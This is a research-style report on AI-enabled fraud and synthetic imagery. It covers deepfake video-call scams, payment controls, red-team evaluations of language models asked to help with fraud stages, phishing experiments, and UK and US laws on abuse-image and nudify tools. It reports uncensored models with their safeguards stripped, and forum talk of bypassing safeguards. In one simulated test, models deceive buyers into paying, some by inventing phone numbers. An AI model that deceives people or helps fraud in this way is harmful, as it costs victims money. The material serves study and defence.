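Arup is a London-based engineering firm. According to Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*, an employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message in mid-January 2024, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) reports that the employee's doubts faded when he joined a video call and saw the officer and several colleagues. All the other participants on the call were fake.

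The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* describes an "encrypted" meeting in which the supposed officer spent most of the time giving investment instructions and then left in a hurry. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the police believe the fraudsters prerecorded the whole meeting using public clips of the officer, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. After the call, the fraudsters sent payment instructions by instant message.

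Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, according to Fortune (2024). The police received a report on 29 January, after he had made all the transfers (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). Arup did not confirm that it was the victim until May, the South China Morning Post reported.

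In its account, the government does not name any software or mention any recovered money, and the case was still open in June 2024. The Standard reported that the fraudsters also held one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff, but it is unclear how they handled them. If those calls were live, the fraudsters needed a tool that works in real time, which they did not need for the group meeting.

### A finance director in Singapore, March 2025

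The second case took four days from first contact to recovery, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025).

- **24 March:** Someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational contacted its finance director on WhatsApp. He invited the director to a video conference about restructuring the regional business and put him in touch with a supposed lawyer, who stressed confidentiality. The fraudsters got the director to sign a non-disclosure agreement.
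- **25 March:** They brought the conference forward by a day. On Zoom, the director saw deepfakes of the chief executive and others.
- **26 March:** On instructions from the call and the "lawyer", he sent over US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another company's account in Singapore. The fraudsters controlled that account and moved over US$494,000 to Hong Kong.
- **27 March:** They asked for another US$1.4 million. The director realised that it was a scam and alerted HSBC, which told the police.
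- **28 March:** Hong Kong police withheld the money that had reached accounts there, and Singapore police seized the rest.

The police named no software and did not say whether the people on the screen could answer questions. They reported that the money had been withheld and seized, but not that it had been returned. The fraudsters' second request probably saved the company's money, because it led the director to raise the alarm one day after paying.

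### How typical these cases are

*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) analyses 167 documented frauds from around the world between 2019 and 2025 that involved AI or deepfakes. The number rose sharply after 2022, when generative tools became widely available. Companies were the more common targets at first and bore most of the losses, but both targeting and losses later shifted towards individuals. The study also finds that targeted regulation in China reduced people's exposure to such fraud.

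A collection of documented cases includes only frauds that someone noticed, attributed to AI and made public. Part of the rise in documented cases may come from people starting to look for them. Hong Kong police, for example, have kept separate figures on deepfake fraud only since 2023, and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. Large losses attract reporters, which would make companies look like the main victims, although a company may prefer to keep quiet. A fall in documented cases in one country could mean less fraud or less reporting.

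The 167 cases are also a tiny fraction of the total. In 2025 alone, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, according to its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Only 135 of these concerned business email compromise, the category that includes fake instructions from executives. These 135 complaints made up about one in 180 of the 24,768 in that category and accounted for $30 million of its $3.05 billion in losses.

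Victims often can't tell whether an offender used AI, so the true share could be much higher. The uncertainty is clearest in investment fraud, where 6 per cent of complaints mentioned AI, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that about 85 per cent involved a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Some people may also blame AI for a scam that did not use it.

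### Recordings, tools and the call

Fraudsters can easily get recordings of senior executives because executives speak at conferences and present results. Hong Kong police said that the Arup recordings came from YouTube (*Deepfake scam video cost company $26M*). Chen and Hu describe a technique that adds interference to pictures so that deepfake tools cannot read them, but it does not protect recordings that are already public. Intervening at this step would therefore achieve little.

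Fraudsters can choose from many tools. A spokesman for Hong Kong's computer emergency response team told Chen and Hu that open-source tools and commercial software let amateurs make good deepfakes cheaply. The Record reported that a United Nations agency found more than ten sellers offering deepfake software on Telegram specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. C4ADS found that many of the companies behind such products do both legal and illegal business. A seller could build its product on an open model without the buyer knowing. The Arup and Singapore cases are therefore not evidence about open models in particular.

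The calls depended at least as much on staging as on technology. In May 2026 the Singapore Police Force published footage from another fraud, in which the victim believed he was meeting Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and foreign officials (*Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials*, 2026). The speakers' lips did not match their words, and all the speech came through one account. But the fake prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks, and a supposed lawyer followed up afterwards. The victim transferred at least S$4.9 million, according to Mothership's *Fake Zoom call with PM Wong* (2026).

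Fraudsters who play a recording have to keep the victim from asking questions, because a recording cannot answer them. A Hong Kong police inspector said that they pose as bosses because subordinates seldom interrupt them, and that they leave quickly to avoid questions. IFEC's *AI scams* (2025) reports that Hong Kong police advise people to ask the caller to make a particular gesture or to try speaking another language. Either test would probably have exposed the Arup meeting as fake. Both are less reliable against live face-swapping, which workers in scam compounds already use. The police also recommend agreeing on a secret code word in advance, which does not depend on spotting flaws in the picture.

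### Controls on cloning tools and on payments

| Control | What it involves | If the offender runs an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Consent check | Before cloning a voice, the provider asks its owner to record a set sentence | Fails, because no provider is there to ask |
| Watermark | The tool hides a signal in the audio or video for other software to detect | Fails if the offender removes or disables it |
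| Call-back | The employee phones the person who supposedly asked for the money, using a number the company already holds | Survives |
| Second approver | Another employee must approve the payment | Survives if that employee checks independently |

Consent checks and watermarks are still worth having on provider-run tools, where they could stop less determined offenders. A watermark helps the victim only if the meeting or phone service checks for it and warns them in time. The absence of a watermark does not show whether a video is real or fake, since genuine video has none either.

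The two payment controls also work against frauds that involve no cloning. The Singapore Police Force (2026) reports that in April 2026 an employee in Singapore paid a fraudster whose email address differed from a supplier's by a few letters. Asking the supplier about the new bank details before paying would have exposed the fraud. The real supplier exposed it the next day, and the authorities recovered the full amount.

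The cases show how these controls can fail. The Arup fraudsters invited other employees to the meeting, so a second approver might have seen the same fake officer and approved the payments in good faith. The approver needs to contact the executive separately. In Singapore, the non-disclosure agreement gave the director a reason not to consult anyone. A company could adopt a rule that confidentiality never prevents an employee from verifying a payment. The Arup employee's check with head office revealed the fraud, but only after the fifteenth transfer.

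In "distress" scams, a caller uses a relative's cloned voice to claim an emergency. Victims in the United States reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025, according to the FBI. Families can use call-backs, as companies do, by hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number. They can also agree on a code word.

*AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise* recommends that banks use AI to spot uncertainty early and slow risky transactions, so that a person has time to judge them.

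Once a victim has sent money, fraudsters disperse it through mule accounts. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58 per cent. That figure covers only cases in which the team had a chance to act, so it overstates the chance of recovery for victims who report late. Freezing an account can also protect later victims. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received over $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri, and whose owner had also fallen for a scam and was passing money on. When a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account the following month, the receiving bank questioned the payment and the sending bank recalled it.

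Some account holders knowingly take part in the fraud. In *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts*, Ma describes a two-week operation against people who ran accounts for scammers. The largest case involved a director who had sent HK$134 million to criminals posing as the company's chief executive.

### Predicting a phone scammer's next move

A phone scammer tries to keep the victim on the line, which stops the victim from calling anyone else. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a crime script to help people during the call. They labelled the purpose of scammers' statements in 571 Korean cases in which the scammers posed as prosecutors, and tested which purposes regularly followed one another. They then fine-tuned small open language models on 22,712 partial conversations, half from scams and half from a scenario in which a real police officer issues a summons. Each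 model takes a transcript of the call so far, classifies the call as a scam or not, predicts the caller's next statement and explains its purpose.

The best fine-tuned model classified 98 per cent of test conversations correctly, against 90 per cent for the best of three commercial models, a version of GPT-4o. The commercial models had not been trained on these cases, so the comparison favoured the fine-tuned model. That model raised false alarms in about 1 per cent of all test conversations, or roughly 2 per cent of the genuine ones. At that rate, if one call in 1,000 were a scam, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every scam it caught. However, everyday calls should be easier to recognise as harmless than a genuine police summons.

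The researchers also recruited 98 people for a simulated call and divided them into three groups. Everyone was told that the caller might be a real prosecutor or a scammer, then heard and read 40 statements from a scam script in five stages. One group got no warning, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the third saw the model's predictions of the caller's next statements at every stage. The table gives each group's average suspicion rating, with higher numbers meaning more suspicion.

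| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Explaining the listener's alleged involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Setting up a "recorded investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asking for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Announcing a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The differences between the groups were statistically significant only in the last two stages. Kim and colleagues conclude that predictions sustain suspicion better than a single warning, which they found no better overall than no warning. The averages give this conclusion little support. The single-warning group had not yet been warned during the first three stages, so its ratings from those stages can't be used to measure the warning's effect. In the last two stages, it was almost as suspicious as the group that saw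 predictions, and the gaps of 0.27 and 0.10 points are tiny compared with the variation within each group. The experiment is better evidence for warning people when a caller asks about money than for predicting what the caller will say next.

The participants knew the call might be a scam, had no money at stake, and rated their suspicion instead of deciding whether to hang up. Because everyone heard a scam call, the experiment also could not show whether the predictions would make people distrust a real prosecutor.

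The study did not cover cloned voices. But because the system works from a transcript, a more convincing voice would not in itself make the scam harder to detect. The system would need new training data to recognise a fake finance chief, whose requests resemble ordinary business. Scammers can also adapt to the warnings. Kim and colleagues give the example of a caller who responds to a "fake prosecutor" alert by producing forged court documents.

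## Tests of language models at each stage of a fraud

Researchers can also use the steps of a fraud to test how much a language model would help the fraudster. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, they divided fraud into six stages, much as a crime script does, and asked 14 models for help with each.

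### How the evaluation worked

The six stages are planning, reconnaissance (finding out about the target), falsification (inventing an identity or forging documents), engagement (contacting and deceiving the target), evasion (avoiding detection) and scaling (reaching more targets). Mai and colleagues derived them from reports of real incidents and from the British offence of fraud by false representation. A person commits that offence by dishonestly making a false claim in the hope of gain, even if no money arrives. This may be why the list has no stage for receiving and laundering money.

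The researchers chose three scenarios: a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each had three versions, in which the offender was a person with few technical skills, a person with good ones, or an organised group. For every version, they wrote an opening request and a follow-up for each stage, for a total of 12 consecutive requests. They wrote each set twice, once with an openly criminal purpose and once without. The requests stayed the same whatever the model answered, so the tests did not simulate an offender who adapts to the model's replies.

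Police and policy officials who work on fraud took part throughout. In workshops, they reviewed the stages, scenarios and requests, and suggested changes to make them more realistic. They also helped write the scoring rules and scored some of the answers.

Each answer received two scores from 1 to 6. Actionability measures whether an offender could use the answer directly. A refusal scores 1, generic information 2, a draft that needs more work 3, and ready-to-use material 4. Scores of 5 and 6 are for tools that carry out tasks themselves. Information access measures how much the answer adds to an ordinary web search. Because there were over 20,000 requests, each repeated five times, the researchers used a model, GPT-4.1, to grade the answers. Its agreement with the experts on actionability was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 among the experts.

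### Results by model and by scenario

Most answers were of little use to a criminal. On actionability, 88.5 per cent scored 1 or 2, and 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more. On information access, 67.5 per cent scored 1 or 2, and 7.5 per cent scored 4 or more.

The choice of model affected actionability more than anything else. Two of the 14 were "uncensored" open models, fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. They scored 4 or more on actionability in 22.5 per cent of their answers, four times the overall rate. The fine-tuning did not remove the safeguards completely, and one of these models still advised the user to be honest while inventing backstories for dating profiles.

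*An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the AI Security Institute's summary, states that the most helpful answers came "almost entirely" from open models with weakened or missing safeguards. The published figures do not fit this claim well. The researchers tested many of the other models in several settings, so the two uncensored models gave only about one in 15 of the answers. If 22.5 per cent of their answers scored 4 or more, they would account for roughly a quarter of the answers with such scores on actionability and about a tenth of those on information access. Most of the other high-scoring answers came from unmodified models. When the requests were not openly criminal, Mistral Medium, a provider-run model, had the highest average score for information access.

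Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful, and whether the supposed offender had technical skills made little difference. Results varied more between scenarios. When the purpose was openly criminal, models almost always refused to help with identity theft, which involved the most technical requests (an average of 1.17 for actionability). They were slightly less strict about romance scams (1.46) and executive impersonation (1.62). When the purpose was not openly criminal, the average for identity theft rose to 1.89, still below the level of generic information.

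Mai and colleagues did not publish scores for each stage, although they must have them, since every request belonged to a stage. Such scores would need careful interpretation because the stages always came in the same order. By the time a model reached evasion, it had already received several suspicious requests, and in one case that progression appeared in its written reasoning as the reason for refusing. To compare the stages fairly, the researchers would have to vary the order or test each stage in a separate conversation.

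### An answer, a gain and a crime

A model can answer a criminal request without making the offender more capable. Someone who already has a convincing fake bank letter gains nothing by asking a model for one. Even when a model does make an offender more capable, this may not lead to more crime. A fraudster who can write to twice as many people, but has only one bank account for receiving money, may not make any more from the fraud.

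The evaluation measures only the models' answers. Nobody tried to plan a fraud with and without a model, and no target received a message. The score for information access comes closest to measuring how much a model helps, but its comparison with a web search relies on experts' judgement of what the search would find. In an earlier abstract, Mai and colleagues concluded that models give "minimal practical assistance with complex criminal activity". The current version limits the claim to information that models provide when the user makes little effort to get past their safeguards, which is as much as the experiment can support.

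Measuring how much a model helps someone commit fraud would require a trial with people. Researchers could give inexperienced volunteers a harmless task that mimics part of a fraud, and randomly assign each of them a search engine, a provider-run model or an uncensored open model. Experts who did not know which tool each volunteer had used could then judge the results. Measuring the effect on crime is harder, because it requires knowing how many victims there would have been without the models.

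### Phishing emails sent to volunteers

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study, so nobody lost money.

The study had no group that received emails written by people, which the volunteers might have clicked on just as often. The result therefore doesn't show whether AI makes phishing more dangerous, though it is often read that way. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers were more cautious because they had agreed to take part in research about emails, but this could equally have made them readier to open whatever arrived.

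The differences between models are also weak evidence. Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's model produced clicks, compared with none of the 40 from DeepSeek's. If every email had the same 4.5 per cent chance of success, 40 emails would produce no clicks about one time in six. The emails also followed different templates, and some stories may have been more tempting than others.

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) compared phishing emails written by AI and by people, using 101 volunteers recruited mainly around universities and divided into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click, emails by human experts 54 per cent, fully automated AI emails 54 per cent, and AI emails with some human help 56 per cent. With about 25 people in each group, the last three rates are too close to tell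 apart.

The AI emails did far better than ordinary phishing, but the ordinary emails were generic, whereas the software looked up each recipient online and personalised its messages. The gap therefore reflects personalisation as much as AI, and human experts achieved the same effect. The software would mostly save an expert time. Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, but they did not observe any real campaign. A novice might gain more than an expert, since a novice cannot write such emails alone. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers built and ran the software themselves.

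### Current models in the role of the scammer

These experiments used models that are now old. Heiding and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest model in the AI Security Institute's evaluation was Claude Sonnet 4.5. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten newer models in November 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and the open model Kimi K3. Squire had each model carry out a scam instead of asking it for advice, so the study is not a replication.

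The scam is common on second-hand marketplaces. A seller offers furniture for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model played both the seller and the buyer in 120 conversations, with four types of buyer ranging from trusting to guarded. In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61 per cent), the buyer paid in advance, usually by the third exchange.

The six open models in the test obtained payment in 544 of 720 conversations (76 per cent), compared with 193 of 480 (40 per cent) for the four provider-run models. But results varied widely among the provider-run models. Grok refused every time, while GPT-6.1 collected the fee from all 90 of the less guarded buyers, so someone running this particular scam would hardly need an open model.

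Guarded buyers wanted evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person. Only Kimi regularly persuaded them, in 19 of 30 conversations, often by inventing a telephone number. A name and number given in a chat on a real marketplace therefore do not prove that the seller is genuine.

Squire's instructions did not mention a scam or state that the furniture did not exist, so some models may have taken the seller for an honest person with an unusual way of charging for delivery. This helps explain why they were so much more compliant than the models that Mai and colleagues tested. It is only a partial explanation, because in 133 conversations the seller model identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages and the buyer still paid.

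Counting refusals would have been a misleading measure of safety, because Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused but agreed in 88 conversations that the buyer could pay on delivery, which would leave a scammer with nothing. Squire recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money, which is closer to the crime than the wording of an answer. However, the money and the buyers were imaginary, and the buyers' instructions told them to want the furniture and mentioned a simulation. Squire does not offer the 61 per cent as an estimate for real people. The test also began with an interested buyer and ended with a promise to pay, so it left out the listing, the seller's account and the movement of the money.

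### What offenders discuss on forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs that offenders use such models in practice. They searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for AI-related words. The search returned 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Many have nothing to do with generative AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt". The researchers used software to group the threads by topic and read 3,203 of them closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

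The researchers found that forum members were very interested in AI but that it changed little of what they did. Members often asked for free access to "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise for crime, but seldom reported any success with them. People who said they had developed one of these chatbots admitted that it ran on GPT-J, a small open model, and that anyone could get similar results without their product. Novices who wanted to attack computers preferred ready-made programs. Experienced programmers used AI much as they would in an ordinary job, to save time on routine code.

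Businesses that already depended on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots, approach emails and some romance scams, had adopted AI the most. Some people who sold fake sexual encounters used AI to deal with more customers at once, while others used it to make a few encounters more convincing. They also complained that AI was hurting their trade, because potential victims had become warier and some had turned to chatbots for company instead. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI has intensified existing forms of cybercrime without transforming them.

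Safeguards seem to have helped. From late 2024, forum members complained that methods of getting past them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to open models on their own computers, but found them slow, demanding and much less useful. This is among the best available evidence on the use of open language models in crime.

However, Hughes and colleagues studied public forums and could not see private groups, and they suspect that more professional fraudsters are active elsewhere. Scam compounds are professional operations of this kind, and all 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily.

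### Why the tests and the forums disagree

Models can write good phishing emails and hold a short scam conversation, yet the forums show no major change. One possible reason is that fraudsters already had enough text. Before language models, workers in scam compounds could copy and paste from scripts, and forum members traded ready-made material. Other parts of a fraud cost more than the text. Gressel and colleagues report that the identity documents behind a fake profile often cost $70 to $100, whereas the models in Squire's test used about 2.5 cents' worth of computing per payment. A dating site could test this explanation by checking whether, among the fraudulent accounts it removes, those that sent generated messages reached more people or collected more money than the others. If they did not, a shortage of text was probably not what limited fraud.

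The low cost in Squire's test also seems to contradict compound insiders, who said that trafficked workers were cheaper than automated access to a model. Both could be right, because Squire's conversations ended after a few exchanges, while a romance fraud lasts for weeks or months and the model has to process a growing history. Prices may also have changed since the interviews, which ended in 2025. Researchers could resolve much of the discrepancy by running simulated courtships on current models and totaling the cost.

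Hughes and colleagues partly attribute slow adoption to safeguards. If they are right, use should rise when someone removes the safeguards from a capable open model and the modified model runs on ordinary equipment. If forum members still ignore it, something else was holding them back, such as a lack of accounts or a preference for learning from other people.

Offenders who have found a profitable method may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that successful methods usually lead to a trade in tools and guides, but they found no such trade. Records from seized computers would be better evidence than posts, because they would include people who never boast. The forum data stop in December 2025, before most of the models in Squire's test existed. The archive is open to academic researchers, so repeating the study with posts from 2026 should be fairly easy.

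### What an open model adds at each stage

An open model can offer a fraudster two advantages. It rarely refuses once someone has removed its safeguards, and when it runs on the fraudster's own computer, no provider can notice a pattern of misuse and close the account. The AI Security Institute's evaluation covers only the first advantage. The second may matter more for romance fraud, because most of the messages are friendly ones that any model will write.

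The table applies this distinction to the six stages and adds the missing stage. Its entries are inferences, since none of these studies compared the stages directly.

| Stage | What an open model without safeguards could add | What the offender still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Little beyond general advice | Helpers and practical experience |
| Reconnaissance | Little, because provider-run models seldom refused this in the phishing research | Access to the web and information about the target |
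| Falsification | Text for false identities and documents | Working accounts, phone numbers and pictures |
| Engagement | Openly deceptive messages, but hardly any advantage for friendly ones | A way to reach people, and sometimes a cloned voice or face |
| Evasion | Technical advice that other models refuse to give | New accounts when platforms close the old ones |
| Scaling | Large numbers of messages that no provider can monitor | Computing power and many accounts |
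| Receiving the money | Almost nothing | Mule accounts or another way to collect payment |

The entries in the middle column could soon be too low. Both uncensored models in the evaluation were small, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same test on an uncensored version of a model as capable as Kimi K3. The forum members' complaints about quality are also about open models from 2025. The right-hand column should stay accurate for longer.

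Email providers can act at the engagement stage whichever model wrote the message. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of 381 emails and found that it recognised 97 per cent of the phishing emails with no false alarms. Heiding and Lermen are less confident about such filters, since offenders can use the same models to rewrite an email until it passes. They put more trust in technology that proves who sent a message and in identity checks for people who register web addresses, neither of which depends on how well the email is written.

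## Laws against making the images and supplying the tools

Criminal law can apply before the main offence is committed. Police can arrest a burglar before the burglary for going equipped, one of the offences that Cornish matched to steps in a crime script. In English law, going equipped applies only to people who are away from home, so it fits physical tools better than software. The Fraud Act 2006, which has no such limit, makes it an offence to possess anything for use in fraud, including a computer program, and a separate offence to make or supply it.

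Recent British legislation takes a similar approach to synthetic sexual imagery. The table lists the main British and American measures by the stage of the crime script they cover. The section numbers refer to the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which ministers are bringing into force in parts.

| Stage | Measure | What it covers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Section 75 | Possessing guidance on making child sexual abuse images | Not by August 2026 |
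| Acquisition | Sections 72–74 | Making, possessing or supplying a generator of such images | Not by August 2026 |
| Acquisition | Section 99 | Making or supplying a nudify tool | 29 June 2026 |
| Execution | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | 6 February 2026 |
| Execution | US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images, or threatening to | 19 May 2025 |
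| Exit | US Take It Down Act | Removal by platforms within 48 hours | 19 May 2026 |
| Exit | Section 100 | Removal by platforms and search engines within 48 hours | 29 June 2026 |
| Exit | Section 102 | Court orders to delete images | Not by August 2026 |

### Tools for making child sexual abuse imagery

The case for acting before anyone makes an image is strongest for child sexual abuse imagery, because a tool built to make it has no lawful users. A nudify tool could have some, since some adults agree to sexual images of themselves.

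The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has legal permission to view child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. They placed 65 per cent of the 2025 videos in Category A, the most extreme class, compared with 43 per cent of criminal videos made without AI. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found more AI images than in all of 2025.

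The charity's figure of a 26,385 per cent rise in videos is correct, but it is so large mostly because the charity found few in 2024. A real increase is very likely, because video generators improved a great deal in 2025, but its size is uncertain. Analysts can count only what they find or what people report, so the total depends on where they look and excludes material that people make and keep to themselves. One prolific offender could also account for many videos.

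Analysts may also mistake AI-generated material for photographs. Sometimes they can tell an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never happened. They don't have this clue when the child is unknown or invented, so they may miss a larger share of AI material as it becomes more realistic. AI-generated material is still a small part of the illegal imagery that the IWF deals with.

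These totals do not show which models offenders used. Better evidence about open models comes from a dark web forum that IWF analysts examined in December 2025. The forum offered 202 models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors and influencers. Since these were downloadable files, at least some of this abuse depends on open models. The number of files does not show how many people used them.

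The IWF stresses that adapters are hard to remove once people have downloaded them. This is the main argument for making possession an offence, since the person with the file may be the only one left to act against.

Section 72 of the Act will make it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a program, file or service for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer one. Sections 73 and 74 contain matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The maximum sentence is five years. People have a defence if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what they had, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

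An offence this broad could also apply to people who test models for safety. Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery partly for legal reasons. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can permit organisations to possess generators for purposes such as testing what a model can do. Testers who fine-tuned a model to imitate an offender could otherwise commit the offence themselves.

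Other jurisdictions had not gone as far when the IWF published its report in early 2026. No US federal law explicitly prohibited these generators. One US district court had found that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, but not their production. The European Union was negotiating a directive that would criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing models designed to make such images.

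### The British offence of supplying a nudify tool

The ban on nudify tools came later in the same bill. In a letter to Lord Davies, Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt (2026) explained that the government was responding to an amendment from Baroness Bertin and carrying out its strategy on violence against women and girls.

Under section 99, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was for that use, so the prosecution does not have to prove what the supplier intended. Suppliers have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent.

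Possessing a nudify tool is not an offence under this section, so someone who downloads one at home breaks no law on intimate images of adults until they make or request an image. This leaves the acquisition stage uncovered for the offenders whom no provider can observe. But possessing a nudify tool is weaker evidence of a harmful plan than possessing a generator of child abuse images, because some people want sexual images of themselves or of consenting partners.

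Online services that store users' files are exempt if they did not know a file was a generator and removed it promptly once they knew. A host that left files up after someone had reported them, as Hugging Face did in 2025, could lose the exemption if the files counted as generators and British courts had jurisdiction.

The offence covers British nationals and companies acting abroad. Foreign operators will be harder to reach, especially as most nudify sites hide their owner's name. The police have also had little time to use the law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which contains police guidance, came out on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect.

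### Which tools would the law catch?

Almost any capable image model can help someone make a fake nude, at least after fine-tuning. A ban based on capability would therefore cover Stable Diffusion and Wan along with the nudify services built on models like them. Section 99 is instead based on what a tool is supplied for. The table applies its wording to five kinds of tool that offenders have used, but courts may well judge some of them differently.

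| Tool | Supplied for making fake intimate images? | Could the supplier prove all reasonable steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Website that advertises undressing | Yes | No, if it merely mentions consent in its terms |
| "Photo editor" that its own ads promote for undressing | Probably, because the ads are part of the circumstances | Unlikely without filters |
| Adapter of a named actress with innocent sample pictures | Doubtful | Difficult, since the maker cannot control its use |
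| General image editor without filters | Probably not at first, but less clear once its operator knows that most requests are sexual | Not easily, because filters exist |
| General-purpose open model | Probably not | Uncertain |

People who favour broad wording can point to the hundreds of nudify apps disguised as innocent tools. If the law covered only tools whose harmful purpose was stated openly, operators would state a different one. Operators who avoid finding out what their customers do would also benefit if prosecutors had to prove what the supplier knew or intended, as the Fraud Act requires for people who make or supply tools for fraud. Under the reasonable-person test, a court can consider the advertising, the templates and the absence of filters.

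The wording is also hard on honest developers. They have to prove the defence, possibly after an arrest, and it is not yet clear what "all reasonable steps" means for a model they cannot control after release. Filtering the training data might count, but fine-tuning can undo it. If a court decided that developers had to keep the parameters private, the law would effectively ban open image models. Developers and hosts may withdraw lawful tools rather than take that risk. Civitai did so when it banned even models made with the consent of the person depicted, though it was also under pressure from payment companies.

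The objection seems manageable for general-purpose models. A developer needs the defence only if a reasonable person would think the model was for making intimate images, and few would think that of a model released for illustrators and researchers. Unfiltered image editors and adapters that depict real people are much harder cases, and guidance on them would help more than a narrower offence. It could state, for example, that an online editor should check uploaded and finished pictures for nudity, and that an adapter's maker should have the consent of the person it depicts.

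### When a model's provider is an accomplice

Without a special offence for tools, prosecutors have to use the ordinary law on helping someone commit a crime. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined how this law would apply in Germany when a user makes child sexual abuse images. Computer scientists wrote scenarios, which two prosecutors and two legal scholars assessed separately before settling their differences in discussion.

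In the basic scenario, a developer publishes a general-purpose image model for download with up-to-date safeguards. The user who makes the images is the main offender. The developer could be guilty of aiding the crime, but only if they acted with intent, not just carelessly. Intent here can include knowing that the crime may happen and accepting the risk. The up-to-date safeguards make a finding of intent unlikely, but missing or outdated safeguards would support one.

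The safeguards must be up to date when the user downloads the model or, if the provider runs it, at every request, because the provider can keep improving them. This seems to favour open developers, whose responsibility is fixed once the user has the file. But a developer who keeps offering an old model could become more exposed to liability as better safeguards appear, since each new download would count separately.

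If someone other than the developer modifies a model, liability shifts mainly to whoever changed it last, so the maker of an adapter for abuse images would be much easier to hold liable than the developer of the base model. Advertising nudity as one of the model's uses can also help prove intent.

Terms of use do not protect the developer. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that a clause forbidding abuse images could even count as evidence that the developer foresaw the risk and accepted it. This should worry developers of video models, since Kamachee and colleagues found that licence terms were the safeguard these developers disclosed most often. The argument is convincing if a developer wrote the clause and did nothing else, but if they also filtered the data and tested the model, using the clause as evidence against them would punish them for warning users.

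A provider that monitors its service, or assesses risks as the EU's AI Act requires of some providers, may learn about abuse and become liable if it does not act. Some companies might therefore prefer not to look for abuse. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still recommend provider-run services over downloadable models, because a provider that discovers abuse can stop it.

This analysis interprets statutes and applies them to invented cases, and courts may disagree with it. It also does not carry over directly to images of adults, which can be lawful if the person consented. Who stands trial also varies between countries. In Germany only individuals can commit crimes, so the person legally responsible for a company would face the charge. In Britain the company itself can be guilty if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their authority, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's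 *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).

### Lawsuits against nudify operators

American authorities have so far relied more on civil lawsuits. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months, according to the complaint. By June 2025, ten of them had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop running such sites.

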